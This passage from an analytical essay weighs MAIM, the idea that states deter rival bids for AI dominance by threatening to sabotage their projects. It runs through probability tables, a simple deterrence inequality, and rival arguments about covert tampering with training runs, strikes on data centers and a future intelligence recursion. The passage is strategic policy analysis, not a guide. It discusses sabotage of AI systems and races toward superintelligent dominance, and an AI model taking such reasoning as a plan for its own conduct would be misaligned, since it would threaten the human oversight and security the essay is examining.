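The probability of deterrence falls to about one in eight, almost entirely because of the 0.2. A defender of MAIM could reasonably dispute that number, because private companies announce plans that their governments may later forbid, and a president could fear sabotage without having told anyone at OpenAI. Abecassis suggests that officials might let companies keep racing because they fear that any interference would make their country lose the lead. The results change considerably when the inputs change.

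| Change to the example | Deterrence | No crossing | Unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Chance of open pursuit under deterrence is 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Chance of open pursuit is 0.6 under all three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Chance of open pursuit under unwillingness is 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Chance of silence under no crossing is 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
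| Deterrence starts at 0.6, the others at 0.2 each | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Deterrence starts at 0.25, the others at 0.375 each | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The starting value of 0.25 in the last row is close to Delaney's overall figure for MAIM, but his forecast is about the future and assumes that China interferes with American AI. With the original chances, someone would have to start about 78 percent sure of deterrence to end up thinking it more likely than not.

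It is much less certain whether the absence of known sabotage is better explained by no project having crossed the line that would provoke an attack or by governments being unwilling to attack. The answer depends on whether companies would be a little less open if governments were willing to attack an intelligence recursion, and nobody has good evidence on that. It would also be a mistake to count OpenAI's target and Anthropic's 26 percent as independent evidence, because both come from the same race between the same few companies.

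Adding secret sabotage as a possible explanation changes little. If all four explanations start with a probability of 0.25 and secret sabotage had a 0.7 chance of staying hidden, the lack of public reports lowers the probability of secret sabotage only to 0.19.

The absence of sabotage could later become strong evidence that governments are unwilling to attack. Suppose a company announced in 2028 that it was running a recursion, and a year passed without interference. The chance of such a year might be 0.2 if governments were willing to attack, and would be close to 1 if they were unwilling. The absence of sabotage would then favor unwillingness by about five to one.

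### Would the threat stop a government that wants to win?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter a rival. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a government that halts its AI program suffers "essentially the same costs" as one whose program is attacked, because it loses the program either way. A threatened government may as well continue and hope that its program survives.

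Suppose winning is worth V to a government, and the attempt brings losses of c, including wasted chips and the risk of war. Sabotage stops the attempt with probability p. The government expects to gain (1 − p) × V, so it has reason to hold back only if that is less than c, which means p must be greater than 1 − c/V. If V is ten times c, sabotage has to succeed more than nine times in ten to deter the attempt.

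Abecassis doubts that the threat of sabotage could deter a government that hopes for world dominance, because sabotage imposes delays and costs but can't guarantee failure. To deter such a government, he argues, a rival would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would also make a wider war more likely. He allows that leaders often dislike gambles, and that they might give up a bid that was likely to fail even if weighing the expected gains and losses favored trying.

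Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival who won't stop. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, would encourage the rival to use safer ones. The rival would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could justify escalating. They don't believe that a government that expected all this would press ahead whatever the consequences.

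This is a reasonable defense of making threats, since a policy that slows a rival down and reveals its intentions is worth having. But that result is much weaker than a balance in which no great power tries for dominance.

The record supports Abecassis's doubts about covert methods. Developers routinely recover from failed training runs, and hidden tampering would probably delay them by weeks. The evidence on physical attack counts somewhat against him, because Amazon had not restored its Gulf regions more than eight months after the first strike. This evidence doesn't establish whether the prospect of such losses would deter anyone, or whether threats would steer companies toward safer methods. In 2026 companies moved toward automated research, the method Hendrycks and Khoja most want to discourage, but neither government had threatened to sabotage them for it.

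Abecassis also argues that the case for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give a state leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the state can't tell when an attack would be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with each state's own spying and develop into international verification.

Anthropic's conduct bears on the view that states need a strong motive, such as fear of sabotage, to accept verification. In response to public concern about AI, it published its automation figures and planned to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own staff's. Some transparency evidently doesn't require a threat of sabotage. But Anthropic was opening itself to evaluators it chose, which is very different from admitting inspectors acting for Beijing.

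### Would a government carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney focus on the state making the threat. Most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage, and those views would have to reverse before a leader could confidently order an attack. The leader would also need to be very sure that the rival was about to become dominant, and would still have to consider how the rival might respond. They note that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

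Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that security officials will grasp the stakes of superintelligence as they study it. The RAND group had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a state threatening to stop it is defending itself.

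Their argument about the nuclear danger undermines their own position. If American hints of a nuclear response already deter destructive hacking, as they believe, those hints should also deter China from the larger kinds of sabotage that MAIM relies on, such as attacking a data center's power supply. Quietly tampering with a single training run would be less likely to provoke a nuclear response, but it would also do less damage.

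The record bears more directly on norms and awareness. Up to late 2026, neither government publicly treated the other's frontier projects as a justification for attack, and the idea of bombing data centers drew condemnation when a think tank raised it. Wildeford and Delaney were right about the first 21 months after the paper appeared, but Hendrycks and Khoja predicted a change as AI advanced, so they could still be right about 2028.

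Delaney gives another reason for restraint, which fits the record well. China may expect to catch up soon after any American advance, and if it can, it has no need to sabotage the leader. But if Chinese companies kept up partly by distillation, as American agencies claimed, they needed access to American models. During a recursion, a developer might keep its best systems to itself. Beijing would then have to attack, steal the weights or accept a growing gap.
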